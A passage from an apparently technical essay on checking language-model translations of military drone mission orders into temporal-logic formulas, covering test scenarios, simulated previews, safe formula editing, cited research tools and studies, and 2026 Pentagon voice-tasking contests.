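| The vehicle searches the airfield, then the harbour | Reject | ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅ | Forbids |
| Fog closes the harbour, and the vehicle goes straight to the airfield | Accept | ∅, {a}, ∅ | Forbids |
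| The vehicle drives in and out of the harbour gate, then searches the airfield | Reject | ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ | Allows |
| The convoy leaves but breaks down just beyond the last house, and the vehicle enters the village | Reject | ∅, {h}, {a, c}, {v, c}, {c} | Allows |

The faulty formula φ would fail the scenario in which the vehicle searches the airfield first. Even φ*, which translates the order correctly, gives a different verdict from the staff on three of the five scenarios. The fog scenario shows that the order needs an exception for a closed harbour.

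The drive through the harbour gate produces the same trace as the full search, but the staff accept only the search. Software can detect this conflict before anyone has written a formula. The remedy is to add a proposition that becomes true only when the vehicle has finished searching the harbour.

The commander's answers to the software's questions would not reveal this. Question 3 uses the same trace, but a commander who reads "the vehicle visits the harbour and then the airfield" will probably picture a proper search and accept. Question 4 has the same weakness, because a commander told that the convoy has left won't picture it stranded outside the village. The staff should therefore write scenarios in ordinary language, and somebody should then work out what the vehicle's sensors would report in each one to turn it into a trace.

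LTLTalk provides some indirect evidence that examples from the user help. The software's first choice was the intended formula in 15 of 50 runs with one demonstration per task, and in 22 of 50 with two. But these were examples of success, and Gavran and colleagues note that users get confused when asked to show how not to do a task. Staff may find it easier to think of unacceptable missions if they take each reason for the order and ask how a vehicle could obey the order's wording while defeating that purpose.

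This test depends on how well the staff understand the commander. If the staff also forget about fog, a formula that ignores it will pass all their scenarios. They may also misjudge what the commander would accept, so the commander should confirm the verdicts. The staff should write the scenarios before seeing the formula, because people who have read it may be tempted to choose ones it handles correctly.

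## Simulated previews of the mission

The staff's scenarios can cover only what the staff think of, but watching a simulation of the mission may bring up other objections. An operator who sees the vehicle wait for forty minutes in full view of the village may realise that the wait would draw attention to the convoy, a concern nobody had thought to put in the order.

A mission preview is a simulation of a plan that satisfies the generated formula, and the operator watches it before launch. Drawing the simulation requires details that the trace ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ leaves out: which road the vehicle takes, how long the drive lasts and who can see it. If the road to the airfield runs past a school as the children are leaving, the operator can object even though neither the order nor the formula mentions a school.

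### From a plan to a changed formula

A preview takes six steps:

1. Choose a plan. The obvious choice is the one that the planner would send to the vehicle.
2. Choose the surroundings. Somebody has to decide when the convoy leaves, whether the harbour gate is open and what the weather is like, because the vehicle controls none of these.
3. Run the simulation. Software moves the vehicle over the terrain at a realistic speed and works out at each moment which of the propositions h, a, v and c are true.
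4. Show it on a map, in a three-dimensional scene or through a headset. Text beside the picture should give the propositions in words, such as "in the village: no".
5. Record the operator's verdict together with the plan, the starting position and the surroundings, since the verdict applies only to that mission.
6. Turn any objection into a change to the formula.

Changing the formula takes the most care. Suppose the operator has accepted a preview with the trace ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅ and rejected one with ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅. Adding G ¬a would rule out both traces. F(h ∧ F a) and F a ∧ (¬a U h) both agree with the two verdicts, so the software must still determine whether the vehicle may visit the airfield before the harbour if it returns there afterwards. It can ask the operator for a reason or show a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas. It should then repeat the automatic checks and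 test the new formula against every recorded verdict.

If the operator objects to the school road, the specification needs a new proposition, because no formula built from h, a, v and c can refer to the road. The operator could instead ask the planner for another route, but the formula would still allow the school road, so the vehicle might take it if it has to replan.

### When the preview looks right

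Suppose the harbour is 4 km from the base, the airfield is 9 km from it, and the two are 6 km apart. The translator has again produced the faulty formula, φ = F h ∧ F a ∧ (¬v W c), and the planner looks for the shortest drive that reaches both places. The drive is 4 + 6 = 10 km if it goes to the harbour first and 9 + 6 = 15 km if it goes to the airfield first. The planner chooses the harbour-first route, the preview shows the mission the commander ordered, and the operator approves it.

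A week later, the unit reuses the formula for a vehicle at a forward post, 8 km from the harbour and 3 km from the airfield. The harbour-first route is now 14 km and the airfield-first route 9 km, so the vehicle searches the airfield first.

Both routes include the 6 km between the two places, so the planner's choice depends only on which place is nearer the start. If the start is nearer the harbour, the operator will not see the fault in the preview, however often they watch it. If the planner also counted the drive back to base, both routes would be 19 km, and the one shown in the preview would depend on how the software breaks ties.

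The fault can also appear during the original mission. If a blocked road forces the vehicle to replan when it is closer to the airfield, it will go to the airfield first.

The preview shows only one of the behaviours that φ allows. It therefore encourages the habit of looking for one good plan, which the software now supplies. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing example paths may have focused their participants on too small a part of what a specification allowed. A convincing animation could have the same effect.

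### Choosing what to show

The easiest remedy is to vary the starting position. One preview from the base and another from a point nearer the airfield are enough to expose the missing sequence. The software must remove "the vehicle starts at base" from D, the list of known facts, before planning the second route.

The convoy's timing matters too. Suppose the shortest road from the harbour to the airfield runs through the village. Under φ, the vehicle takes this road if the convoy has left and a detour if it hasn't. If the translator had written G ¬v instead of ¬v W c, the vehicle would take the detour in both cases, and an operator in a hurry might ask why. Another preview could show the convoy breaking down just beyond the last house, a case that even φ* doesn't handle as the commander would want.

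The software can also ask the planner for an allowed plan as unlike the first as possible. This requires a measure of how different two plans are. Counting the pairs of places that the vehicle first reaches in the opposite order works better than counting the steps at which two traces differ. Compared with ∅, {h}, {a}, ∅, the reversed mission ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅ differs at two steps, but ∅, ∅, {h}, {a}, which is the original mission with a late departure, differs at three. A planner that counted steps would therefore choose the late departure. Under the count of reversed pairs, the reversed mission scores 1 and the late one 0.

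The planner also needs a limit on route length, or it may return an absurd tour. But a tight limit can hide the fault. From the base, the airfield-first route is 50% longer than the shortest route, so a limit of 20% over the shortest would exclude it.

The automatic check of whether φ guarantees the unit's standing rules can also supply previews. If φ allows a mission that breaks a rule, the model checker returns one, the software plays it, and the operator decides whether the order overrides the rule. Klaus Havelund describes a similar check in a keynote abstract for a workshop at the NASA Formal Methods symposium. His tool, TaskSAT, tests whether a schedule exists and whether every schedule satisfies a set of LTL properties. This kind of check won't find the airfield-first route unless a standing rule concerns the sequence of searches.

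Operators could also explore the missions that a formula allows. *Simulation under Arbitrary Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) presents a prototype that lets a user step through behaviours that satisfy or violate a formula. For the harbour mission, a tool like this could list "go to the airfield" among the permitted first moves, even if the planner would never choose it. The paper evaluates the prototype's speed and leaves to future work whether it helps people find truly different cases.

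### How many random previews are enough

Instead of choosing the conditions, the software could draw them at random. If each preview independently has a probability p of revealing a fault, the chance that n previews reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of previews reveal the fault, an operator who watches 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing one that does. A 95% chance requires 59 previews (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up), which take about an hour at a minute each. If only 1% of previews reveal the fault, the operator has to watch 299 for the same chance.

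These figures assume that the operator notices the fault whenever it appears. If the operator notices it half the time, p falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the number of previews needed for a 95% chance of noticing it rises from 59 to 119. Even 20 clean previews don't rule out a fairly common fault, since one that appears in 14% of previews has about a 5% chance of appearing in none of the 20.

The previews must also be independent. Exactly half of the traces that φ allows are in the wrong order, so five drawn at random from all the allowed traces would expose the fault with probability 97%. But 59 previews of the shortest route from the base would never expose it, because they all show the same route. Most random traces, however, take detours that no planner would choose, and the operator may reject them for that reason alone.

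Missions are more realistic when the starting positions are drawn at random and the planner chooses each route. If one launch site in twenty is closer to the airfield than to the harbour, each preview has a 5% chance of showing the fault, and the operator needs 59 previews to be 95% sure of seeing it, or just one if they deliberately choose that site.

### Errors in the simulator

A preview can look wrong because the simulator is wrong. An operator who mistakes a simulator error for a formula error may add a needless restriction. After seeing many simulator errors, an operator may also dismiss a real fault in the formula as a simulator error. Showing the propositions and the result of checking the simulated trace against the formula beside the picture helps operators tell the two kinds of error apart.

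| What the operator sees | Do the propositions match the picture? | Does the trace satisfy the formula? | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle visits the airfield before the harbour | Yes | Yes | The formula |
| The vehicle is among the houses, but the text reads "in the village: no" | No | Yes | The map, or the software that sets v |
| The vehicle crosses a flooded ford at full speed | Yes | Yes | The terrain model |
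| The vehicle slides off its route into the village while the convoy is there | Yes | No | The simulated motion, or a plan that the vehicle can't follow |

A wrong formula usually makes the simulated vehicle drive believably to the wrong place. A simulator error may produce movement that no real vehicle could make, which is easy to spot. It may instead produce a believable mission that the real vehicle can't repeat, which gives the operator no reason to object.

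If the simulator draws the convoy as a single dot, the whole convoy leaves the village at the same moment, and the preview looks right even if, in the field, a tracker on the lead truck sets c. The operator could see that fault only if the simulator drew every truck and set c from a simulated tracker.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, acknowledge a similar weakness in their software for directing groups of robots. The software assumes robots can reliably carry out actions such as fetching water, although legged robots struggle to handle equipment while moving over rough ground. It also assumes robots never lose contact with the operator.

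### Tools that let people try out a specification

FRET, the NASA tool behind the FRETish language, includes a simulator for individual requirements. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a screen that shows each signal as a line over time, as in a diagram of a digital circuit. The user can change any signal at any step. FRET turns the edited trace into a small state machine, the model checker NuSMV tests it against the requirement's formula, and FRET displays the steps at which the requirement holds. For the village rule, the user could make v true before c and see the requirement fail.

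The user supplies the events, so no planner steers the preview towards the shortest route. But the user has to think of visiting the airfield first, and someone who tries only the harbour-first mission will miss the fault. Giannakopoulou and colleagues do not report testing whether users find wrong requirements this way.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used FRET to formalise 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress, as described in *Plenty to FRET About*. An expert on the dressing task and an expert on FRET checked every formalised requirement. Clarifying the original requirements took about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert over ten weeks. The researchers didn't record how many misunderstandings the discussions resolved, so there is no error rate to compare with a preview's.

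Two of their requirements show what a preview of signals can miss. One required the robot to listen for the user's speech while it was talking, and the other required it to stop talking when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only what the robot does after it detects speech. In a simulation, the user would switch on the "speech detected" signal and the robot would fall silent. That would look right for both requirements, although the formula doesn't require the robot to listen.

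ASMETA is a set of tools for abstract state machines, which describe a system by its current state and the rules for changing it, so software can run the specification directly. *Developing a Prototype of a Mechanical Ventilator Controller from Requirements to Code* (2021) describes a simulator, an animator and a tool that runs written scenarios and checks them against the expected behaviour. Gargantini and Riccobene (2022) explain that in a scenario, an observer sets the conditions around the machine, lets it take a step, and checks its outputs and internal state. For the harbour mission, a scenario could set "the convoy has left" to false and check after each step that the vehicle is outside the village. Bombarda, Bonfanti and Gargantini have also made it possible to connect the model to a graphical interface, so that people can operate it like a finished product.

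The rules of a state machine describe how it gets from one state to the next. The formula F h ∧ F a leaves that to the planner, so a preview of a formula reflects the planner's preferences as much as the formula itself. State machines share some of the other problems, though. *Addressing Client Needs for Cloud Computing using Formal Foundations* (2018), which applies ASMETA to cloud services, notes that a scenario usually follows one path, and that simulation records are sometimes so long that design faults are hard to find in them.

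*Scenario Checker* (Snook, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that shows a model's behaviour to people who know the field, who judge it themselves. The team found a detailed specification for European railway signalling difficult to understand without its accompanying scenarios. This experience from practitioners is useful, but it doesn't measure how often people detect wrong specifications.

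### The human-swarm study

Chen and colleagues measured how people work with machine-made plans in a simulated emergency at a chemical plant. In their system, an LTL formula governs the order of tasks such as rescuing casualties and putting out fires. A language model proposes the steps of each task, and other software divides the steps among the robots. The operator can correct what the cameras have recognised, revise the proposed steps and reassign robots by dragging them on the screen.

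Eighteen volunteers, three of them with professional expertise, worked through three scenarios of increasing difficulty. The researchers compared planning by hand to planning with the system.

| Measure | By hand | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Planning quality, judged against experts' answers | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Planning time for non-experts | 101 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Average number of interactions with the robots | 3.49 | 0.79 |

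Volunteers' workload ratings fell by 49%, while stress estimates based on heart rate and skin response fell by about 11%. The paper's abstract describes the 49% as a fall in physiological stress, but in the results that figure comes from the workload questionnaire.

Human verification also improved the plans. In a separate test, removing it cut planning quality from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. In one case, the software classified green smoke as a useful resource, and an expert corrected the label to a toxic gas fire. This suggests that people can catch concrete mistakes when they see them on a screen. But experts had written the mission formula beforehand, and the study didn't measure whether anyone would notice an error in it.

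The formula printed in the paper would have made a good test. According to the text, rescues must come before all other tasks, but no part of the formula stops the robots from putting out a fire first. The formula also requires the following at every step (propositions renamed here):

(trapped ∨ poisoned) U (rescue ∧ monitor).

If nobody at the plant is trapped or poisoned, this formula is true only while the robots are carrying out a rescue, so they would have to carry out rescues throughout the mission even though nobody needs one.

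The software may have used a different version of the formula, and the paper also lists the task order separately. In a trial with real robots in a 16-by-14-metre model plant, the software gave rescues priority over fires. But when a robot found an injured person partway through, the software assigned the rescue to a group already fighting a fire, and that group put the fire out first. An observer could have taken this for a sensible exception or for a sign that the formula lacked the rule, and couldn't have told which from the trial alone. The system's progress display wouldn't have helped, because it tracks the mission against the formula and would show a mission that follows a wrong formula as on course. A preview of a plant with a fire and no casualties could have exposed the other fault, since no sensible plan satisfies the printed formula there.

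## Operator editing of the generated specification

An operator who corrects a fault exposed by a preview or test scenario can introduce a new one, and the risk depends on what the operator edits. In the harbour mission, the generated formula is still φ = F h ∧ F a ∧ (¬v W c), and the operator wants to stop the vehicle from searching the airfield first.

| What the operator edits | Skill needed | What an edit can fix | New mistakes it invites |
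|---|---|---|---|
| The order | Clear writing | An ambiguous word, a missing exception | The translator may change parts that were right |
| Structured English | Knowing what each option means | The trigger or timing of a rule | A wrong option that still reads well |
| Translations of single phrases | Reading and writing short formulas | One misread phrase | A correct part in the wrong place |
| The formula | Writing LTL | Anything that the logic and the propositions can express | A wrong operator, a missing "always", a misplaced bracket |

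None of these edits repairs a badly chosen proposition, such as a c that depends on the tracker on the lead truck.

### Rewriting the order

The operator could replace "Search the harbour, then the airfield" with "Search the airfield, but stay away from it until you have been in the harbour". Editing the sentence takes no knowledge of logic. A commander can also edit it to add something the order left out, such as what to do if fog closes the harbour.

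After a rewrite, the translator starts again and may produce ¬v U c for the village sentence, even though nobody changed that sentence and the first translation was right. Rewording alone caused errors in tests by Andresel and colleagues, so the operator has to check the whole formula again.

### Correcting single phrases

Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, introduced a way to correct a translation without redrafting it. Their tool works in a loop:

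1. A prompt gives a language model a short description of LTL, two worked examples and the sentence to translate.
2. The model writes an explanation, a list that pairs phrases with pieces of formula, and a complete formula.
3. The tool repeats the request (three times in the tests) and displays the most common version of each piece, with a confidence score based on the votes. A menu offers the alternatives.
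4. The user adds, changes or deletes pairs. The tool puts the resulting list into the prompt, and the model writes a new formula.
5. The loop ends when the user approves the formula.

For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool produced G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to hold at every step. The researchers changed the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b", and the model then produced the correct G(a → b). A user has to know some logic to make that edit, because "→ b" is an incomplete formula.

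To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a neural translator. The first translation by Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, matched the expert's formula for 16 sentences (44%). Corrections raised the total to 31 (86%). The 15 repaired translations took an average of 1.86 rounds of correction, and at most three. The other five sentences needed translation by hand, including one that a commander might well say, "Once a happened, b won't happen again".

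The researchers made the corrections themselves, and they knew which formula each expert wanted. The 86% therefore measures how well people fluent in LTL can steer the model towards a known formula. An operator may not know the right formula in advance. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), or "b now or at the next step". Many readers would expect b at both of the following steps and would have corrected the formula differently.

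The model can also make mistakes when it rebuilds the formula, even if each phrase is translated correctly. Cosler and colleagues took 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and Bloom, an open model, had not. When they gave Bloom the phrase translations from Codex, it translated only four of the sentences correctly.

In the harbour order, the operator might change the piece for "then the airfield" from F a to F a ∧ (¬a U h). The model could fit this in as

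F(h ∧ F a ∧ (¬a U h)) ∧ (¬v W c).

The formula includes the operator's clause but applies it only from a step at which the vehicle is already in the harbour. The clause is immediately true at that step, so it forbids nothing. The vehicle may still visit the airfield before the harbour if it returns to the airfield later.

### Combining the parts mechanically

SynthTL avoids this problem by using ordinary software to assemble the complete formula. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) designed it for long computer chip specifications and describe it in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*. A language model splits the text into a tree. Each node holds a phrase, with symbols standing in for parts of it, and a formula that uses those symbols. Each of those parts becomes its own node, and the software builds the complete formula by replacing each symbol with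 the formula for its part.

For the harbour order, the top node would be P ∧ Q, where P stands for the sentence about the searches and Q for the one about the village. The operator changes the formula for P from F h ∧ F a to F a ∧ (¬a U h). Substitution then gives φ*. This edit cannot change the village rule because that rule belongs to another node.

If the user changes a node's formula, the tool checks the chip design against the specification again. If the user changes a phrase or how it splits, the model also has to produce new parts and formulas, which the user must approve. When a design fails, the tool flags the nodes most likely to be responsible.

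The researchers tested SynthTL with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three parts of a widely used standard for communication inside chips, each up to 643 words long. All six runs ended in a correct specification, but the person in charge had to supply 16 to 26 of the formulas in trees of 47 to 61 nodes. For comparison, an idealised version of nl2spec was given correct phrase translations from the start. It combined them wrongly in all six runs, even when given larger correct pieces instead. A 16-word mission order would be much easier to reassemble. The researchers had reference formulas from earlier work, so the test measures how much work correction takes, not whether an operator would choose the right formula.

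SynthTL lets the user accept several readings of a phrase, then searches for a combination that the design satisfies. This would be dangerous in a mission tool. Suppose an operator accepts both F h ∧ F a and F a ∧ (¬a U h) as readings of "then", and the plan goes to the airfield first. Only F h ∧ F a, which ignores order, fits the plan, so the tool would keep the wrong reading. An operator should settle on one reading before anyone checks a plan against it.

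### Filling in fields

Structured English hides the logic from the operator. FRETish, which ARTEMIS uses as a step between an order and its formula, has six fields, as Mendoza and colleagues explain. The component, "shall" and response fields are compulsory. To repair the harbour order, let s be a new proposition, harbour_visited, that becomes true when the vehicle first enters the harbour and then stays true. The missing rule could look like this:

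| Field | Purpose | Entry for the harbour order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the rule is in force | (empty, so throughout the mission) |
| Condition | What triggers the rule | whenever at_airfield |
| Component | Which system must obey | the vehicle |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| Timing | When the response must happen | immediately |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy harbour_visited |

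The sentence reads "Whenever at_airfield, the vehicle shall immediately satisfy harbour_visited". It translates to G(a → s), which means the vehicle is never at the airfield before it has been in the harbour. Adding it to φ gives a formula equivalent to φ*. If s became true only when the vehicle had finished its search, the sentence would also rule out going to the airfield after only a quick drive through the harbour gate.

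Each choice of fields has a fixed translation, so the operator can't misplace a temporal operator here, but can easily choose the wrong option. Choosing "eventually" instead of "immediately" changes the rule to G(a → F s), which requires the vehicle to have visited the harbour by some time after it reaches the airfield. The generated formula already required that, so the edit changes nothing, even though the new sentence mentions both places and sounds like a rule about their order. An unnecessary scope can also do harm, since "while the convoy is present" would let the vehicle search in either order once the convoy had left.

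A FRETish requirement can have only one scope and one timing, so even this short order needs several sentences. An operator who edits one sentence has to consider how it works with the others.

### What people get wrong in LTL

Editing the formula directly gives the most freedom, but it often goes wrong. In the studies led from Brown University and reported in *Little Tricky Logic*, 47% of the formulas that students wrote for English sentences were wrong, as were 28% of those by researchers who had used LTL before. Both groups did better at reading formulas, with students describing about 23% wrongly and researchers 15%.

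The study sorts the errors by the belief behind them. The table counts wrong answers from 57 students in a class, 29 researchers, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Each researcher answered fewer questions, so the groups aren't directly comparable.

| Mistaken belief | Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students | Effect on the harbour mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until" doesn't require the awaited event | Judging traces | 29 | 2 | 9 | The operator writes ¬v U c, and every plan fails |
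| The condition before "until" must end when the awaited event happens | Describing formulas | 15 | 1 | 5 | The operator thinks the village rule sends the vehicle in when the convoy leaves |
| A rule applies throughout without an "always" | Writing formulas | 47 | 7 | 10 | A reporting rule applies only at the first step |
| "Eventually" picks out the first occasion | Writing formulas | 12 | 4 | 3 | F(h ∧ F a) seems to rule out an earlier visit to the airfield |

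English encourages the second of these beliefs about "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot that stays in its dock until its battery is full with one whose motor runs until it reaches its destination. The charged robot may remain in the dock, but most people would expect the motor to stop. In both cases, the temporal operator U allows the activity to either continue or stop.

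In their 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues also tested 64 people on finite traces. Thirty-one answers contained mistakes about how long a trace has to be. In seven answers, participants missed that no finite trace with a red light can satisfy a rule that requires another red light after each one. In four, they took ¬X blue to mean that a second step must exist, although the formula is also true when there isn't one.

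A rule that uses X can fail at the last step, as the delivery robot's charging rule did. A weaker version of X is always true at the last step. If the rule "report at the step after reaching the airfield" used the weaker version, a plan could end at the airfield without a report, and the commander has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Some mistakes are less dangerous because software can catch them. A few people wrote formulas like G green U G ¬green for a light that stays on and then goes off for good. The first G covers the whole trace, so the formula is wrong even though it sounds right. The same mistake in the harbour order gives (G ¬a) U h. Since the vehicle starts at base, this bans the airfield for the whole mission and contradicts F a, so the satisfiability check rejects it. By contrast, F(h ∧ F a) passes every automatic check.

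### Training and its limits

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, describes the LTL Tutor, a free online course companion based on the catalogue of mistakes. The tutor asks learners to choose the formula that fits an English sentence, or to match formulas with traces. It makes the wrong options by changing the right formula slightly, such as by removing a G or moving a bracket, and each change is typical of one misconception. When a learner picks a wrong option, the tutor shows a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas. After at least five mistakes, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception.

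By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. A missing or imagined "always" accounted for 29% of the errors. In another 24%, the learner expected a formula to be stricter than it is, a belief that leads people to write over-permissive formulas. These shares partly reflect the design of the tutor, which asks more questions about whatever a learner finds difficult. The paper doesn't compare people who practised with people who didn't, so it can't show how much practice an operator would need.

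Even specialists make mistakes with these formulas. Prasad and colleagues contrast F x with ¬x U x to illustrate how people expect a formula to be stricter than it is. But the two are equivalent, because if x ever becomes true, there is a first step at which it does, and x is false until then.

An operator without training should therefore not edit formulas directly. If three independent edits each went wrong as often as the researchers' answers, all three would be right only 37% of the time, or 15% at the students' error rate. These figures are rough illustrations, because the study chose questions to elicit mistakes and participants had no tools to test their answers.

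Untrained people can still judge the effect of an edit. Prasad, Austen and colleagues report that their tool PICK, which has users classify distinguishing traces, worked significantly better than showing users the formulas. They said in a 2026 talk that people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements, depending on the task.

### A safe editing routine

The same comparison of traces can protect an edit, whichever text the operator changes:

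1. Save the current formula, the definitions of its propositions and all earlier verdicts. Write down a trace that shows the fault. Here it is ∅, {a}, {h}, ∅, which φ allows and should forbid.
2. Change one part, and leave any other correction for another round.
3. Have software compare the old formula φ with the new formula φ′. A trace that satisfies D ∧ φ ∧ ¬φ′ is behaviour that the edit removes, and one that satisfies D ∧ φ′ ∧ ¬φ is behaviour that it adds. The operator sees a few examples of each, in words or on a map.
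4. Repeat the automatic checks, and test φ′ against the saved verdicts and the staff's scenarios.
5. Run the model checker on the old plan, which should now fail if it contained the fault. Then make a new plan and check that.
6. Record the change.

Step 3 is worth the trouble even for a small edit. Suppose the operator knows that the missing clause is ¬a U h and types it in front of the village rule, but closes a bracket too late:

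φ′ = F h ∧ F a ∧ (¬a U (h ∧ (¬v W c))).

This fixes the search order, since φ′ forbids the airfield until the vehicle has reached the harbour. But the village rule is now inside the "until" and takes effect only once the vehicle is in the harbour. The trace ∅, {v}, {h}, {a}, ∅ satisfies φ′, although the vehicle drives through the village while the convoy is still there. If the road through the village is the shortest route to the harbour, the planner will choose it and the plan will pass model checking.

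The other checks would probably miss this. Some trace satisfies φ′, some trace violates it, and the vehicle can always obey it by avoiding the village. The staff's five scenarios give the same results for φ′ as for φ*. A template restatement would read "stay away from the airfield until in the harbour and out of the village weakly until the convoy has left", which sounds close to the order.

Comparing the two formulas exposes the fault. The edit removes 195 of the 1,280 four-step traces counted earlier, all with the airfield before the harbour. It also adds 39 traces, all with the vehicle in the village before the convoy has left. The operator only wanted to forbid something, so the edit should have added nothing. A solver will always find an added trace if one exists, and the operator can see what is wrong with the trace without understanding the brackets.

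The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the operator replaces F h ∧ F a with F(h ∧ F a), the edit removes 145 of the four-step traces and adds none, but 50 of the remaining traces still include a visit to the airfield before the harbour. The test scenario "airfield, harbour, airfield again" would expose them, so the operator should go through the relevant scenarios again after the edit.

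The record should state who made each change and why, with the old and new text, the traces shown and the operator's verdicts. It should include changes made by software, since tools such as LTLGUARD try to resolve conflicts between formulas automatically. A correction can also affect later missions. Andresel and colleagues describe a translator by Xu and colleagues that adds users' corrections to the examples it learns from. If a correction is wrong, the translator may repeat the mistake in other orders, and the unit will need the record to find the source.

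## Fitting the checks between a military order and a launch

Writing scenarios, answering questions, watching previews and comparing edits could take a morning, but some orders leave only minutes. The checks a unit can use depend on how much time it has, who can answer questions, and what its software turns an order into.

### Tasking by voice and plain language in late 2026

The US military wants its troops to direct uncrewed vehicles in ordinary English. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a contest worth up to $100 million, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the goal as software that translates a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General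 Frank Donovan, who directs the Group, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He added that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes a sample order from the guidance to companies. Vehicles should hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Let p mean that a craft is holding position, and b that a threat has crossed the line. The obvious translation of the exception is p W b, which keeps the craft in place until a threat crosses. The craft can then attack, flee or stay put and still satisfy the formula, but the commander probably has one of these in mind.

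Strachan's *Team Players* gives another sample order, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". If the vessel's radar reaches 25 km, no craft can do both, and the order doesn't give either part priority. An automatic conflict check would find this only if somebody had supplied the radar's range.

On 19 November 2026, the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced that it had advanced the programme. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, and the department will publish the contest's results when it ends. The announcement doesn't mention voice or plain language, and no one has published a figure for how often the contestants' software misreads an order.

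Some contestants want a narrow role for language models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or handle weapons and targeting. The Decoder reports that several defence officials also want to limit generative AI to translation, and that SpaceX and xAI are competing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its proposal had been successful.

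A model restricted to translation can't control the vehicle directly, but it can still write a wrong specification. If it drops the "then" from the harbour order, it can change where the vehicle goes. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing could change an order's meaning.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for uncrewed forces should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on career fields in robotics. Decisions about the headquarters and career fields will affect who checks a mission. Breaking Defense describes the Orchestrator as usable by an ordinary service member without special training, and such a person can't be expected to read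 temporal logic.

### What existing systems produce from an order

No fielded military system is publicly known to turn orders into temporal-logic specifications. One may exist, since companies keep many details of their software private, but public descriptions suggest that they use other methods.

Anura, made by Primordial Labs, lets soldiers control drones by voice. The company's chief executive told Military Times (2025) that Anura breaks the speaker's intent into a sequence of instructions, tracks their progress and can change them as it goes. It uses no large language models. The company planned to supply at least 8,000 licences for Army experiments in 2025, and Janes reports that special operations soldiers were already using the software.

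Scout AI's Fury uses a large AI model. In the demonstration described by Scout AI (2026), it built a plan from a commander's stated objective and submitted the plan for approval before carrying it out. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that Fury then writes instructions for each vehicle in JSON, a common text format for data. Chen and colleagues' system for robot swarms does use LTL, but it is a research project.

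An operator can spot a wrong search order more easily in a list of instructions than in a formula, for example when the list begins with "go to the airfield". But the list doesn't state which rules the vehicle must still obey when the software changes the plan. An operator who approves "harbour, airfield, base" has not said whether the vehicle may go to the airfield first if a road closes. Scenarios and previews can test software that produces only a list, but satisfiability checks and distinguishing traces need a formula, so the procedure below applies in full only to software that produces one.

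### Confirmation briefs, backbriefs and rehearsals

Armed forces had to check whether people understood orders long before they had machines to direct. The US Army field manuals FM 5-0, on planning, and FM 6-0, on command and staff work, describe three methods for doing this.

Immediately after receiving the order, subordinate leaders give the commander a confirmation brief, in which they state their understanding of the commander's intent, their own tasks, and how their mission relates to those of other units. Once they have had time to plan, they give a backbrief on how they intend to accomplish the mission. In a rehearsal, the people involved practise the key actions, which can range from working through them on a map to performing them on the ground with all their equipment.

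| Human check | What the commander finds out | Closest machine counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation brief | Whether the subordinate understood the order and its purpose | A restatement of the formula, with questions about distinguishing traces | Any statement of purpose |
| Backbrief | How the subordinate will carry out the mission | The plan, the model checker's verdict and a preview | Reasons for the plan, and an account of what happens if it fails |
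| Rehearsal | Whether the plan works when people act it out | Previews and scenarios | Participants who notice problems and remember them |

After the harbour order, a lieutenant might say, "We search the harbour first because anyone who runs will head for the airfield." The commander can correct this reason before any planning begins if it is wrong, and a lieutenant who has it right will probably act sensibly when fog closes the harbour. The restatement "stay away from the airfield until in the harbour" doesn't give the reason, even when it is accurate, because the formula doesn't include the order's purpose.

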